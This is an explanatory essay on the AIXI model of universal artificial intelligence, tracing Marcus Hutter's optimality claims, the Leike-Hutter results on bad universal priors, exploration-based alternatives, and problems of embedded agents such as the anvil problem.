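# The claim that AIXI defines optimal general intelligence

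## What is AIXI, and who says it is optimal?

AIXI is a mathematical model of an artificial agent that learns to act well in surroundings it knows nothing about. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter, now at Google DeepMind and the Australian National University, introduced it in 2000. The agent considers every hypothesis about its surroundings that a computer program could express, gives shorter programs more weight, and takes the action with the highest expected reward over its lifetime. The name joins "AI" to the Greek letter ξ (xi), Hutter's symbol for the weighted mixture of hypotheses. No computer can run AIXI exactly, but Hutter and others present it as the formal ideal of general intelligence, an upper limit that real systems can approach. How strong that claim is depends on the meaning of "optimal", a word Hutter has used in several senses since 2000.

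### Agent and environment

In the AIXI model, an agent and its environment interact in repeated cycles. In each cycle the agent takes an action, such as moving a limb, and the environment returns an observation, such as a camera image, and a number called the reward. Rewards may be rare. In chess, for example, they could be +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 at all other times. A policy is a rule that gives the agent's next action for every possible history of actions, observations and rewards. The horizon is how far ahead the agent counts rewards. In the simplest version of AIXI, the agent counts them until the end of a fixed lifetime.

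In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter (2003) models the agent and the environment as two computers joined by two tapes. The agent writes its actions on one tape for the environment to read, and the environment writes observations and rewards on the other. Each computer also has a private work tape. Only the environment assigns rewards, because humans will eventually be the environment and will want to dictate what counts as good. The agent may use the entire history to choose an action, so the framework does not need the common reinforcement learning assumptions that the latest observation contains everything relevant and that the environment's statistics never change.

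If the agent knew the probability of every response to every action, it could find the best policy with expectimax, a standard procedure that alternates between averaging over possible responses and choosing the best action, up to the horizon. Hutter calls this part unremarkable. The difficulty is what to use when the probabilities are unknown. Hutter took his answer from a theory of prediction that Ray Solomonoff published in 1964.

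### Predicting with programs

Solomonoff's theory measures simplicity by program length. The programs run on a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program, and the choice of machine determines the programming language. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it on the chosen machine. A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a short loop prints it, while a record of a million coin flips almost always needs a program about as long as the record.

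Now suppose the machine is fed coin flips instead of a written program. A particular program of 3 bits comes up one time in eight, one of 20 bits about one time in a million, and one of ℓ bits with probability 2<sup>−ℓ</sup>. The chance that the output begins with a given string is the sum of these probabilities over all the programs whose output begins that way. This sum is Solomonoff's universal prior. It gives some weight to every computable explanation, following Epicurus's advice to keep every explanation that fits the evidence, and most weight to the short ones, following Ockham's preference for the simplest.

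Solomonoff induction is Bayesian updating from this prior. After each new piece of data, the predictor drops the programs that the data contradict and forecasts from the relative weights of the rest. It is well regarded because of a theorem that Solomonoff proved in 1978. The theorem applies to a binary sequence drawn from any computable probability distribution μ, which the predictor does not know. The expected squared error of the forecasts, added up over the whole infinite sequence, is less than ln 2 times the Kolmogorov complexity of μ, plus a constant. If μ takes 1,000 bits to describe, the bound is about 693 plus the constant. Because the total is finite, the errors must approach zero. Hutter (2000) wrote in *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability* that, computation aside, one could regard sequence prediction as essentially solved.

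Solomonoff's theory covers prediction that has no effect on what is being predicted, as in weather forecasting. AIXI is Hutter's extension of the theory to cases where actions affect what happens next, as when a player makes a move in a game.

### The equation

Hutter put a version of Solomonoff's mixture, in which programs take the agent's actions as input, into the place that the true probabilities occupy in expectimax. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, gives the result in one line:

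$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{o_k r_k} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{o_m r_m} \,[\,r_k + \cdots + r_m\,] \sum_{q:\,U(q,\,a_1..a_m)\,=\,o_1r_1..o_mr_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

Here a, o and r are actions, observations and rewards, k is the current cycle, and m is the last one. U is the universal machine, q is a program that represents a possible environment, and ℓ(q) is its length in bits. The formula is easiest to read from the inside out, starting at the right.

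The innermost sum gives a weight to one complete course of events, from the first cycle to the last. The part before the present cycle has happened, and the rest is conjecture. The sum runs over all programs that output exactly those observations and rewards when they receive exactly those actions, and each program contributes 2 to the power of minus its length. AIXI learns by eliminating programs that would have produced a different past, which contribute nothing to the sum. Chance needs no special treatment, since a noisy environment is equivalent to a mixture of deterministic ones.

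The square bracket is the sum of the rewards from the present cycle to the horizon, and multiplying it by the weight gives that course of events' contribution to the expected reward. The remaining symbols describe a calculation that runs backwards from the end of the agent's life. For each possible history up to the last cycle, the agent sums over the responses that could follow each final action and selects the action with the largest sum. It carries that value back one cycle, sums over the responses there, selects again, and continues until it reaches the present. The leftmost term then gives the action to take now. Averaging and maximising must alternate in this order because a later action can depend on what the agent sees before taking it. Hutter likens the pattern to minimax search in games. After the environment responds, the agent repeats the whole calculation with a history one cycle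 longer.

The formula contains no bonus for curiosity. An AIXI agent explores when it expects to gain more reward from the information than it loses by exploring.

### Two hypotheses

Suppose that only two programs remain, A with 3 bits and B with 5. Their weights are 1/8 and 1/32, or 4/5 and 1/5 when scaled to add up to one. (The scaling does not affect which action the agent chooses.) The agent can go left or right in each round. Going left gives a reward of 0.5 under both programs. Going right gives a reward of 0 under A and 1 under B.

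With one round to play, "right" is worth 1/5 and the agent goes left. With m rounds the calculation changes, because a single attempt at "right" reveals which hypothesis is true. If it pays 1, program A drops out and the agent goes right to the end, for a total of m. If it pays nothing, B drops out and the agent goes left for the other m − 1 rounds, for a total of 0.5(m − 1). The expected value of trying "right" first is

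$$\tfrac{1}{5}\,m + \tfrac{4}{5}\cdot 0.5\,(m-1) = 0.6m - 0.4,$$

against 0.5m for always going left. The two are equal at four rounds, where each is worth 2. The agent explores only if m exceeds 4; with ten rounds the figures are 5.6 and 5.

Neither decision is best under both hypotheses. With ten rounds, the agent earns 4.5 if A is true, while a policy that never tried "right" would have earned 5. With three rounds, the agent always goes left, so if B is true it earns 1.5, half of what was available, and never discovers its mistake. The agent maximises its average reward across the two hypotheses, using weights set by the lengths of their programs, and a machine on which B had the shorter program would reverse those weights.

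### Hutter's claim from 2000 to 2012

Hutter claimed that AIXI was optimal when he introduced the model in April 2000. *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* offered "strong arguments" that AIXI was "the most intelligent unbiased agent possible", where "unbiased" means that the design does not favour any particular environment in advance. The introduction acknowledges "certain difficulties" in proving that the agent is optimal and in establishing in what sense.

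The shorter paper of December 2000 defines optimality. Hutter calls a model universal if it does not depend on the particular environment and can solve any solvable problem and learn any learnable task. The model is universally optimal if, in addition, no program could solve or learn significantly faster, with speed measured in cycles of interaction rather than computing time. Hutter writes that "we expect" the new model to be universally optimal and labels this "our main claim". He supports it partly by proof and partly by analogy. An expectimax agent that knows the true probabilities is optimal by construction, and forecasts from the universal mixture converge to the true probabilities, as in Solomonoff's theorem. The last step, that no other model should converge on the fully informed agent any faster, is extrapolated from results for pure prediction.

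Hutter also pointed out a gap in this argument. The theorem guarantees good forecasts along the history that occurs, but an agent choosing between actions also needs good forecasts for the actions it will not take. The three-round agent above, for example, correctly predicts a payment of 0.5 for every move it makes, but never learns anything about the action "right". Convergence of the forecasts therefore does not guarantee that the agent's actions converge to those of an informed agent. Hutter took encouragement from sequence prediction, where good error bounds hold despite a similar gap.

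The December paper also lists what the definition leaves open. The model depends "(slightly)" on the choice of universal machine, and the only significant arbitrary element is the horizon. In the example, the agent with three rounds and the agent with ten have the same beliefs but act differently. An infinite horizon would remove the choice, but taking the limit naively causes mathematical problems. Shrinking later rewards by a constant factor per cycle reintroduces a horizon, set by the size of the factor. Hutter found some appeal in a horizon that grows with the agent's age, observing that people seldom plan further ahead than about the number of years they have lived, but he was uneasy about building in any such limit from the outset.

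In the 2003 report, which appeared in print in 2007, Hutter repeated the phrase about the most intelligent unbiased agent. He also argued that unlimited computing power would make perfect chess trivial but not driving a car, because nobody has stated precisely what problem the driver has to solve. AI as a whole lacks such a statement, he argued, and AIXI may be viewed as a suggested mathematical definition of it. A theorem cannot settle whether that definition is right, because that depends on whether it captures what people wanted the word "intelligence" for.

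By 2012 the tone was more confident. Hutter described AIXI as apparently the first "sound and complete" theory of a universal optimal rational agent. Hutter's meanings for these words differ from those used in logic. "Complete" means that the agent is "completely and essentially uniquely defined", whereas Bayesian statistics, for instance, leaves the choice of prior to the user. "Sound" means free of internal contradictions. Both properties are desirable in a definition, but neither is evidence of good performance, since a rule that always outputs the same action has both.

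The optimality properties listed in Hutter's review are more modest than the adjectives it uses for AIXI. AIXI is Pareto optimal, which means that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. It also unifies two theories that are themselves optimal. Hutter describes a variant of AIXI, but not AIXI itself, as "self-optimizing", or asymptotically optimal, which means that over time its reward approaches that of an agent that knew the environment from the start. He adds that AIXI is "likely also optimal in other/stronger senses". He acknowledges that some notions of optimality are weaker than one would like, that others are too strong for any agent to satisfy, and that the arguments that AIXI is the most intelligent general-purpose agent have only "partial proofs" behind them. He still calls AIXI a mathematical "solution" of the AI problem (the quotation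 marks are his) and a "gold standard" for practical programs to aim at.

### The claim in 2026

The most recent statement of the idea is in *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a long report that Google DeepMind published in June 2026. Hutter co-wrote it with Shane Legg, a DeepMind co-founder who had worked with him on measuring machine intelligence, and others. *From AGI to ASI* places AI systems on a single continuum, with AIXI as the endpoint. It defines artificial general intelligence as roughly the level of a median human across most cognitive tasks, and superintelligence as a level beyond large, well-coordinated groups of human experts in virtually every domain. The scale is the Legg-Hutter score, which is a policy's expected reward averaged over all computable environments, with more weight on the simpler ones. AIXI maximises this score by definition, because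 AIXI is defined using the same average.

AIXI obtains the highest expected reward under the universal prior, which the report calls "the precise sense in which AIXI is optimal". The report adds that AIXI does not achieve the highest reward in every individual environment, just as the agent with ten rounds lost half a point to a policy that happened to suit hypothesis A. Because AIXI is a learning algorithm, it should be compared with a language model's architecture and training method. A comparison with the trained model would have to give AIXI the same training data. On a particular set of benchmarks, a more specialised method, such as a large neural network, may still do better. The guarantee in AIXI's favour applies as the set of tasks broadens towards all computable ones.

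Genewein and colleagues themselves raise the objection that average performance over all computable worlds may be the wrong measure for systems meant to be useful in this one. One could limit the average to tasks of present and future human interest, but a hard limit would invalidate many of AIXI's optimality guarantees. Applying the guarantees to the physical world also requires assuming that a Turing machine can simulate every physical process that uses finite resources. Most scientists accept this assumption, though the physicist Roger Penrose has proposed that explaining consciousness may require physics that no computer can simulate.

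### Bostrom's optimal Bayesian agent

Writers on the risks of advanced AI have used ideals of this sort mainly as aids to reasoning. Yudkowsky (2015) compares AIXI to the perfect rolling sphere of elementary physics, which is unrealistic but which students must be able to picture before they attempt harder cases. The philosopher Nick Bostrom brought a related ideal to a much larger audience in *Superintelligence* (2014). He describes "an optimal Bayesian agent" in a box of about a page and a half in the first chapter, and people sometimes take it for a description of AIXI.

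Bostrom's agent does resemble AIXI. It starts with a probability for every possible world, meaning every fully specific way things could turn out, and gives simpler worlds higher probabilities. Bostrom pictures the probabilities as sand spread evenly over a sheet of paper, which is divided into one area for each world, with larger areas for simpler worlds. When an observation rules out some worlds, the agent sweeps the sand off their areas and spreads it evenly over the rest. At each step it then takes the action with the highest expected utility.

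Bostrom's agent differs from AIXI in what it values and what it knows at the start. AIXI ranks futures by the numbers it would receive as reward. Bostrom gives his agent a utility function that assigns a value to each possible world, so it could prefer one world to another even if both would send it exactly the same signals. Its prior may also contain any background knowledge the programmers want to include, whereas AIXI starts with none. In the box, Bostrom describes Kolmogorov complexity, which is part of AIXI's definition, as "one way" to make simplicity precise.

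Bostrom argues that such an ideal agent is infeasible because there are too many possible worlds to consider. Even counting only worlds that consist of a single computer monitor in an endless vacuum, with 1,000 by 1,000 pixels that are each permanently on or off, there are 2<sup>1,000,000</sup>, more than the number of computations expected ever to take place in the observable universe. An agent could not even list these worlds, let alone calculate with each one, and they are a tiny fraction of the possibilities. AIXI has the further problem that no program can compute its choices exactly, even with unlimited time. Bostrom still finds such ideals useful, as a standard for judging practical approximations and because one can sometimes work out what an optimal agent would do in a special case. The surrounding chapter describes all of AI as a search for shortcuts that give up some of the ideal's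 optimality or generality but keep good performance where it matters.

In the main text of the box, Bostrom mentions neither AIXI nor Hutter. In an endnote, he gives the formula for Solomonoff's universal prior and cites Hutter's 2005 book for it. He points to the broad use of the optimality notion in economics, statistics, epistemology and other fields, and says he will discuss alternatives in chapter 12. The box therefore supports a general Bayesian ideal and cites Hutter for one way of choosing the prior. Bostrom does not claim there that AIXI in particular is the most intelligent agent possible.

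## Is AIXI the most intelligent agent whatever prior it starts from?

Every universal Turing machine has its own universal prior, so AIXI is a family of agents, one for each prior. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proved that an AIXI agent with one universal prior can score close to the minimum on an intelligence scale that uses another. This contradicted Hutter's claim in 2000 that the model depends only "(slightly)" on the choice of prior.

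### The Legg-Hutter measure

The scale comes from Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*. They surveyed existing definitions and settled on an informal one, that intelligence is an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then put it into a formula:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) := \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$$

Here π is the agent's policy, and E is the set of computable environments whose rewards never add up to more than 1. V is the total reward the policy can expect in environment μ, and it represents success at achieving goals. K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of μ, and each extra bit of complexity halves the environment's weight.

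The measure favors agents that do well across many environments. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue does extremely well at chess, but the chess environment has a small weight and Deep Blue gets little reward in any other. Legg and Hutter rank it below a crude program that records which actions led to reward after which observations and usually repeats the best one, because such a program exploits simple regularities in a great many environments.

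AIXI has the highest possible score on Legg and Hutter's intelligence measure by definition, but only if the agent and the measure use the same prior. Legg and Hutter derived the measure from an ordering of agents that Hutter had designed to match AIXI's equations, so the top score is not independent evidence that AIXI is intelligent. If distant rewards count for little, a program that looks up AIXI's first thousand actions in a stored table and then acts arbitrarily can score almost as well.

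One can also object to the weights that the prior gives to environments. Genewein and colleagues concede that an average over all computable worlds may not be the one that matters in ours, but they argue that any narrower set of environments would bring in strong additional assumptions, at least implicitly. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) similarly objects that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet an agent's score depends almost entirely on the rest. Legg and Hutter defend the weights on the grounds that nobody can weight infinitely many environments equally, and that people already consider it intelligent to prefer simple hypotheses. For example, a test-taker asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 should answer 10, although a fourth-degree polynomial fits the same four numbers and gives 58. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes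 measuring performance across many environments but rejects this appeal to Occam's razor.

The defence shows that the weights must be unequal, but not which environments should have the large ones. Which environments get them depends on the choice of universal machine, because a program that is short in one language may be long in another.

### Why predictors can ignore the choice of machine

For prediction, the choice of universal machine matters little in the long run. Any universal machine can run programs written for any other if it first receives an interpreter. By the invariance theorem, switching machines therefore raises an object's Kolmogorov complexity by at most the length of the interpreter. The limit on a Solomonoff predictor's errors is proportional to complexity, so switching machines adds at most a constant to that limit, however long the sequence is. According to *Realism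 about the external world* (2026), researchers in the field usually regard the choice as largely insignificant and prove only theorems that hold for every universal machine.

But the constant can be enormous. Müller's *Stationary Algorithmic Probability* gives the example of a string s made of a million coin flips. An ordinary machine assigns s a probability of about 2<sup>−1,000,000</sup>. Müller then defines a second machine that prints s when its input is a single 0, and treats any input beginning with 1 as a program for the ordinary machine. The second machine is also universal, but it assigns s a probability of more than one half.

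A predictor with this strange prior would begin by expecting s. If the data came from some other source, the first bit to differ from s would refute that expectation, and the predictor could still use every program for the ordinary machine, each one bit longer. This correction happens because the predictor receives the same data whatever it believes, whereas an agent's beliefs affect which data it receives.

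### Why agents cannot

In the earlier two-hypothesis example, going left gives a reward of 0.5 under both A and B, while going right gives 0 under A and 1 under B. When B's program was 5 bits long, the agent tried "right" only if it had more than four rounds to play.

Suppose that on another machine A still needs 3 bits but B needs 10. The weights are now 1/8 and 1/1,024, which makes the probability of B 1/129. Trying "right" first loses 0.5 if A is true and gains 0.5 in each of the m rounds if B is true. It is worthwhile only if

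$$\tfrac{1}{129}\cdot 0.5\,m > \tfrac{128}{129}\cdot 0.5,$$

that is, if m exceeds 128. Each further bit in B's program doubles this threshold.

If B is true and the agent has 100 rounds, it goes left every time and earns 50 out of a possible 100. Like the three-round agent in the earlier example, it never gets evidence against A. A predictor watching someone else go right would drop A after a single observation under either set of weights, so the five extra bits make little difference to the predictor, even though they halve the agent's reward.

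In this example a longer life solves the problem. Leike and Hutter constructed priors for which it does not.

### Two bad priors

Their constructions rely on how weak the requirement for a universal prior is: it must give every computable environment some weight, but it may give nearly all the weight to one. Leike and Hutter prove that mixing a universal prior with any single environment from AIXI's class, in almost any proportions, produces another universal prior.

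The *indifference prior* applies to an agent with a fixed lifetime of m steps. Leike and Hutter start from an ordinary machine and build one that reads m extra bits before each program, one for each step. When a bit is 1, the new machine swaps the agent's two possible actions at that step before passing the choice to the program. All patterns of bits have equal weight, so for every program in which "left" brings the reward, there is an equally weighted one in which "right" does. Every policy therefore has the same expected reward, which makes every policy optimal and leaves AIXI's behaviour to depend entirely on how it breaks ties. The construction stops working if the agent's lifetime grows while the machine stays the same.

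The *dogmatic prior* also works for agents with unlimited lifetimes. Leike and Hutter take any computable policy π, such as "do nothing", and an ordinary universal mixture ξ. They define an environment ν that behaves exactly like ξ as long as the agent follows π. Once the agent departs from π, ν gives a reward of 0 forever, which they call hell. The new prior puts weight ½ on ν and ε/2 on ξ, where ε can be any small number.

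While the agent follows π, ν and ξ make identical predictions, so its observations cannot change their relative weights. These stay at 1/(1 + ε) for ν and ε/(1 + ε) for ξ, or about 0.909 and 0.091 when ε = 0.1. On a scale where the best possible future is worth 1, leaving π is worth 0 if ν is true and at most 1 if ξ is true, so the expected value of leaving is at most 0.091. The agent therefore continues with π whenever it expects more than 0.1 from doing so. A longer lifetime does not change this, because the punishment would last as long as the benefit. AIXI leaves π only when it expects very little from continuing.

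The Legg-Hutter score has the same problem. Leike and Hutter choose a computable policy that scores close to the minimum under an ordinary prior, then give AIXI a prior that is dogmatic about that policy. The resulting agent is still an AIXI, optimal under its own prior, but it scores close to the minimum under the ordinary one. They call this result "Some AIXIs are Stupid".

For any AIXI agent, we can also define an intelligence measure under which it scores badly. The measure gives almost all its weight to an environment where the agent's first action leads to a reward of 0 forever and every other first action leads to a reward of 1 forever. The agent then scores almost 0, and a policy that starts differently scores almost 1. Similarly, any computable policy, even one that does nothing, scores nearly the maximum under some universal prior.

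### Pareto optimality

Hutter had also proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal whatever its prior. Leike and Hutter showed that every policy is Pareto optimal, so this property does not distinguish AIXI from other agents.

Suppose some rival did at least as well as π in every environment and better in one. The two policies must then choose different actions after some finite history. One can write an environment that replays this history, then gives a reward of 1 forever if the agent takes π's next action and 0 forever otherwise. The environment is computable even if π is not, since its program only has to store one history and one action. The rival does worse than π there, so it does not dominate π. By the same argument, no policy is dominated, however foolish it is. Leike and Hutter call such environments "buddy environments", and they are simple enough that the result also holds for much smaller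 classes than the set of all computable environments.

### What survives

In 2007, Legg and Hutter wrote that AIXI converges to optimal performance in any environment where a general agent can, and their examples included prediction problems and bandit problems (repeated choices between slot machines with unknown payouts). Dogmatic priors give counterexamples in both. In a task that gives a reward of 1 for each correctly predicted bit, a policy that gets only every third bit right averages 1/3, well above the threshold of 0.1. An AIXI agent that is dogmatic about this policy will therefore keep to it and do worse than random guessing, which gets half the bits right. An AIXI agent that maximizes only the next reward still succeeds at prediction. In a bandit problem, a dogmatic prior can keep AIXI on any slot machine that pays something.

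The theorem behind the 2007 statement concerns classes of environments in which a single policy can eventually do well everywhere, and the class of all computable environments is not one of them. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI has no remaining optimality result that is both nontrivial and independent of the prior. They call AIXI a "relative theory of intelligence" but allow that it may still serve as a gold standard for AI.

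AIXI still learns to predict correctly along the path it takes, so its estimate of its future reward converges to the true value.

The other result concerns ergodic Markov decision processes, environments where the next outcome depends only on the present state and action, and where the agent can always get back to any state. A Bayesian agent that considers only such environments, and whose effective horizon grows without limit, converges to the best possible performance. Its hypotheses exclude hell, because an agent in hell cannot return to any other state. The result therefore applies to a more restricted agent than AIXI, which must also consider environments with inescapable states.

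### The search for a natural machine

One objection is that these priors are contrived and that a sensible person would use a natural machine, but there is no accepted definition of "natural". Legg and Hutter admitted in 2007 that changing the machine can change how agents rank. They expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents if the machine was simple, and suggested limiting its complexity. They may well be right. Leike and Hutter prove that bad universal priors exist, not that an ordinary programming language gives rise to one. But nobody has proved that the effect is minor for highly intelligent agents on simple machines.

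Müller tried to measure how natural a computer is, on the idea that unnatural computers should be hard to emulate. The strange machine in his example can emulate the ordinary one using one bit, whereas the ordinary machine needs the whole million-bit string to emulate the strange one. He therefore imagined a random walk in which universal computers emulate one another, and hoped that the share of time spent at each computer would settle at a fixed value. That value would be the measure of the computer's naturalness.

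The walk does not settle down. Müller constructed an endless chain of computers, each of which emulates the next with a probability that quickly approaches 1, so the walk can move along the chain and never return. He also argues that every other attempt must fail, because relabeling the output strings by a computable rule always gives an equally good candidate. Some restricted sets of computers have stable values, but someone has to choose the set.

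A simpler test would accept a machine only if short interpreters connect it to some reference machine in both directions. Leike and Hutter calculated upper bounds on the lengths of these interpreters for their two constructions. In the table, U is the ordinary machine, and K is measured on U.

| Prior | Extra bits to run the bad machine on the ordinary one | Extra bits to run the ordinary machine on the bad one |
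|---|---|---|
| Indifference | K(U) + K(m) + a constant | m |
| Dogmatic | K(U) + K(π) + K(ε) + a constant | −log<sub>2</sub> ε, rounded up |

The test works against the indifference prior when the agent's lifetime is long, since making an agent indifferent for a million steps requires a machine whose programs all carry a million extra bits. The test is much weaker against the dogmatic prior. With ε = 0.1, simulating the ordinary machine on the dogmatic one takes 4 extra bits, and simulating the dogmatic machine on the ordinary one takes few extra bits if the policy is as simple as "do nothing". In any case, as Leike and Hutter point out, the test only moves the problem to the choice of reference machine.

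### Adding exploration

Some claims about AIXI would fail even with a natural machine. In his book on the model, Hutter had conjectured that AIXI was asymptotically optimal in a weak sense. Orseau (2010), in *Optimality Issues of Universal Greedy Agents with Static Priors*, proved that AIXI can be suboptimal and extended the result to any fixed prior. Lattimore and Hutter explain in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (2011) that the key step was to show that AIXI eventually stops exploring. This surprised them because researchers normally assume that a Bayesian agent strikes the right balance between exploring and using what it knows.

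Lattimore and Hutter distinguish two standards of asymptotic optimality. The strong standard requires the gap between the agent's expected future reward and the highest achievable to shrink to zero over time in every environment of the class. The weak standard requires only that the gap's average over time shrink to zero, so the agent may make mistakes forever if they become rare enough.

No policy meets the strong standard in all deterministic computable environments, at least when the agent's discounting of later rewards is computable. The proof uses an environment where "up" gives a reward of ½ and "down" gives 0. A strongly optimal agent must eventually stop choosing "down" many times in a row. But in another environment, identical up to that point, a long enough run of "down" unlocks a reward of 1 for every further "down", and the agent will never discover this. Some ways of discounting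 allow a policy to meet the weak standard, though never a computable one. Under other ways of discounting, no policy can meet it.

Agents that meet the weak standard explore more than AIXI does. BayesExp, which Tor Lattimore described in 2013, adds an exploration component to a Bayesian agent and meets the standard whichever universal machine is used. Thompson sampling, a method first proposed for bandit problems, picks one hypothesis at random according to its current probability, acts for a while as if it were true, and then picks again. In the reweighted example, it would pick B about once in 129 draws, go right, and discover the truth. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (2016) proves that the expected performance of Thompson sampling approaches the optimum. If the environment always allows recovery from mistakes, the agent's average loss per step compared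 with the best policy also approaches zero.

The condition about recovery matters because both standards compare an agent's performance with that of the best policy from its present position. An agent that walks into an inescapable hell still passes, since no policy could do better from there. BayesExp must also take actions that it considers very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. In *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, Leike (2016) finds that asymptotic optimality is the only objective and nontrivial criterion left for the general problem, but he too notes its undesirable properties.

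It is not obvious that an agent should meet such a criterion. AIXI's refusal to explore under a dogmatic prior looks foolish because the hell it avoids is imaginary. If the hell were real, the same refusal would save the agent, and Thompson sampling would sooner or later ruin it. The agent cannot tell which case it is in without taking the action it is avoiding, so it has to rely on its prior. This again raises the question of which prior is reasonable.

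### How recent papers treat the problem

Some recent work repeats the older claims. *Quantum AIXI* (2025) describes AIXI as Pareto optimal and self-optimising in Hutter's original sense. *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) goes further and states that AIXI eventually behaves optimally in any environment to which it gives a nonzero prior probability. Orseau's theorem shows that this is false in general. The 100-round agent is a small counterexample, because it never goes right even though B is true and it gives B a probability of 1/129.

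*Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) treats dependence on the machine as an open problem and cites Leike and Hutter's examples. It partly answers the question of natural machines: if some subclass of machines is especially good for induction, that subclass cannot allow arbitrary weights on machines or mixtures. The paper does not identify such a subclass.

Genewein, Orseau and colleagues note that people often consider the choice of machine irrelevant in the limit, but that in practice it may be more than "a theoretical nuisance". They see choosing a different machine as a softer way to direct the average towards our own world than excluding environments outright. As a possible remedy, they suggest collecting as much data as possible from interesting sources and training an approximate universal predictor or agent on it.

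Such data could include the results of actions the agent would never have tried. In the two-hypothesis example, the agent could learn which hypothesis is true before its first move from a record of somebody else going right. Such records would not help an agent with a dogmatic prior, because ν can agree with all of them and still predict that this particular agent will go to hell if it takes the same action.

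## Does the ideal hold for an agent that is part of its world?

Hutter's model of two computers joined by two tapes puts a boundary around the agent. Only actions, observations and rewards cross it, so no event in the environment can alter the agent's computation. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) compares AIXI to someone playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but does not believe the game is simulating the player. But a real AI system runs on hardware inside the world, and its own actions can damage that hardware.

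An embedded agent is part of the world it reasons about, and that world can change it. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues at Google, 2025) cites a 2019 informal survey of the subject by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant. Difficulties for such an agent include modeling a world that contains it and reasoning about actions that its own program will not take.

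### Why AIXI cannot represent itself

AIXI's hypotheses are all programs, and no program can compute AIXI itself. Pure prediction already shows why. If a computer could run Solomonoff's predictor exactly, a short program could call the predictor at every step and output whichever bit the predictor rated less likely. The predictor would then do badly forever on a computable sequence, which Solomonoff's theorem rules out.

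Choosing actions is even harder. A computer can approximate the mixture's weight for a course of events from below by running more programs for longer and adding the weights of those that fit. But to choose between two actions, the agent must know which has the higher value, and the action with the lower estimate at any stage of the calculation might still end up with the higher one. AIXI is therefore harder to compute than any environment it considers, so its hypotheses do not include an environment that contains an AIXI.

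The guarantee that AIXI learns to predict correctly along its own path assumes that the true environment is one of its hypotheses. Game theorists call this condition a "grain of truth". If two AIXIs play a repeated game, neither has a grain of truth about the other. Meulemans and colleagues point out that the players' forecasts then need not converge, and that the players need not approach a Nash equilibrium, in which neither could gain by changing strategy alone. The two might still predict each other well, but the guarantee no longer applies.

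Adding the missing agent to a player's hypotheses does not help. If the first player adds the second player's policy, its forecasts change, and its best policy may change too. The second player must then add this new policy, which may change the second player's best policy, and so on. A solution needs a set of hypotheses that already contains the agents that reason with it.

The most direct repair is to treat the agent's actions as data. Wyeth and Hutter study an agent they call joint AIXI, which uses Solomonoff's original prior for the whole alternating sequence of actions and responses. Researchers had usually assumed, without proof, that this fails. In the test environment, the reward is the agent's last action, 0 or 1. Wyeth and Hutter show that for some sequences of actions, the predictor never becomes reliably confident that the reward will match the preceding action. But in their proof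 an adversary chooses the actions, and joint AIXI might never produce such a sequence itself, so nobody knows whether it learns to behave well in reasonable environments. Rescaling the probabilities at each step so that they add up to one removes the failure in deterministic environments.

### The anvil problem

The boundary between AIXI and its environment also raises the question of whether AIXI would protect the machine it runs on. According to *Anvil Problem*, a page on the Alignment Forum, Eliezer Yudkowsky predicted that AIXI and a computable variant would sooner or later let an anvil fall on themselves "just to see what happens". He reasoned that neither can conceive of an outside event changing its own computation.

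The premise is correct, but the prediction does not follow from it. AIXI has no separate drive of curiosity, so it would drop the anvil only if it expected to gain reward by it. Its hypotheses include programs in which a falling anvil leads to a reward of 0 forever. An agent that gave these programs enough weight would avoid anvils without understanding what they do to it, but nothing ensures that they get enough weight. An agent with a model of its own hardware could work out that an anvil would destroy it, whereas AIXI has to find a pattern in its experience, which cannot include its own destruction.

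AIXI could learn about threats to its hardware from near misses. If engineers briefly disconnect some of the hardware, the camera might go dark or the arm might stop responding. A program that captures the physics of the hardware would predict these effects, and also that dropping an anvil on the hardware would make them permanent. People who believed the soul was separate from the body learned to avoid blows to the head in much the same way.

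This reply works best for sensors and limbs, which lie outside the boundary. Damage to the computation itself can change which action the agent sends. Say AIXI would have gone left, but a probe in its circuits makes it go right. If the history records "right" as AIXI's own action, the agent treats it as a poor move and learns nothing about probes. A modified AIXI could recompute what it would have chosen at each past step and compare that with what its camera shows. It could then learn, as a regularity in its environment, that some commands fail when a probe is present. The modification still requires hardware that computes AIXI's choices almost perfectly when nobody interferes, and engineers who arrange near misses that do no lasting harm.

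### Missing probability as death

AIXI does have one way to represent its own death. Some programs in its mixture stop, or run forever without producing another observation, and no algorithm can filter them all out. The probabilities of the possible next observations may therefore add up to less than 1, say 0.9. In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) interpret the missing 0.1 as the agent's estimate of its chance of dying at this step, because an agent that receives no more observations takes no more actions. They prove that a reward-maximising agent behaves as if death were a permanent state with a reward of 0.

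This can make an agent sensibly cautious. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) describes an environment in which action 1 always gives a reward of 1, while action 2 gives a reward of 2 but has a one-half chance of ending the interaction each time. The reward at step t is weighted by 2<sup>−t</sup>. The risk of death lowers the value of always choosing action 2 from 2 to 2/3, so always choosing action 1, which is worth 1, is better.

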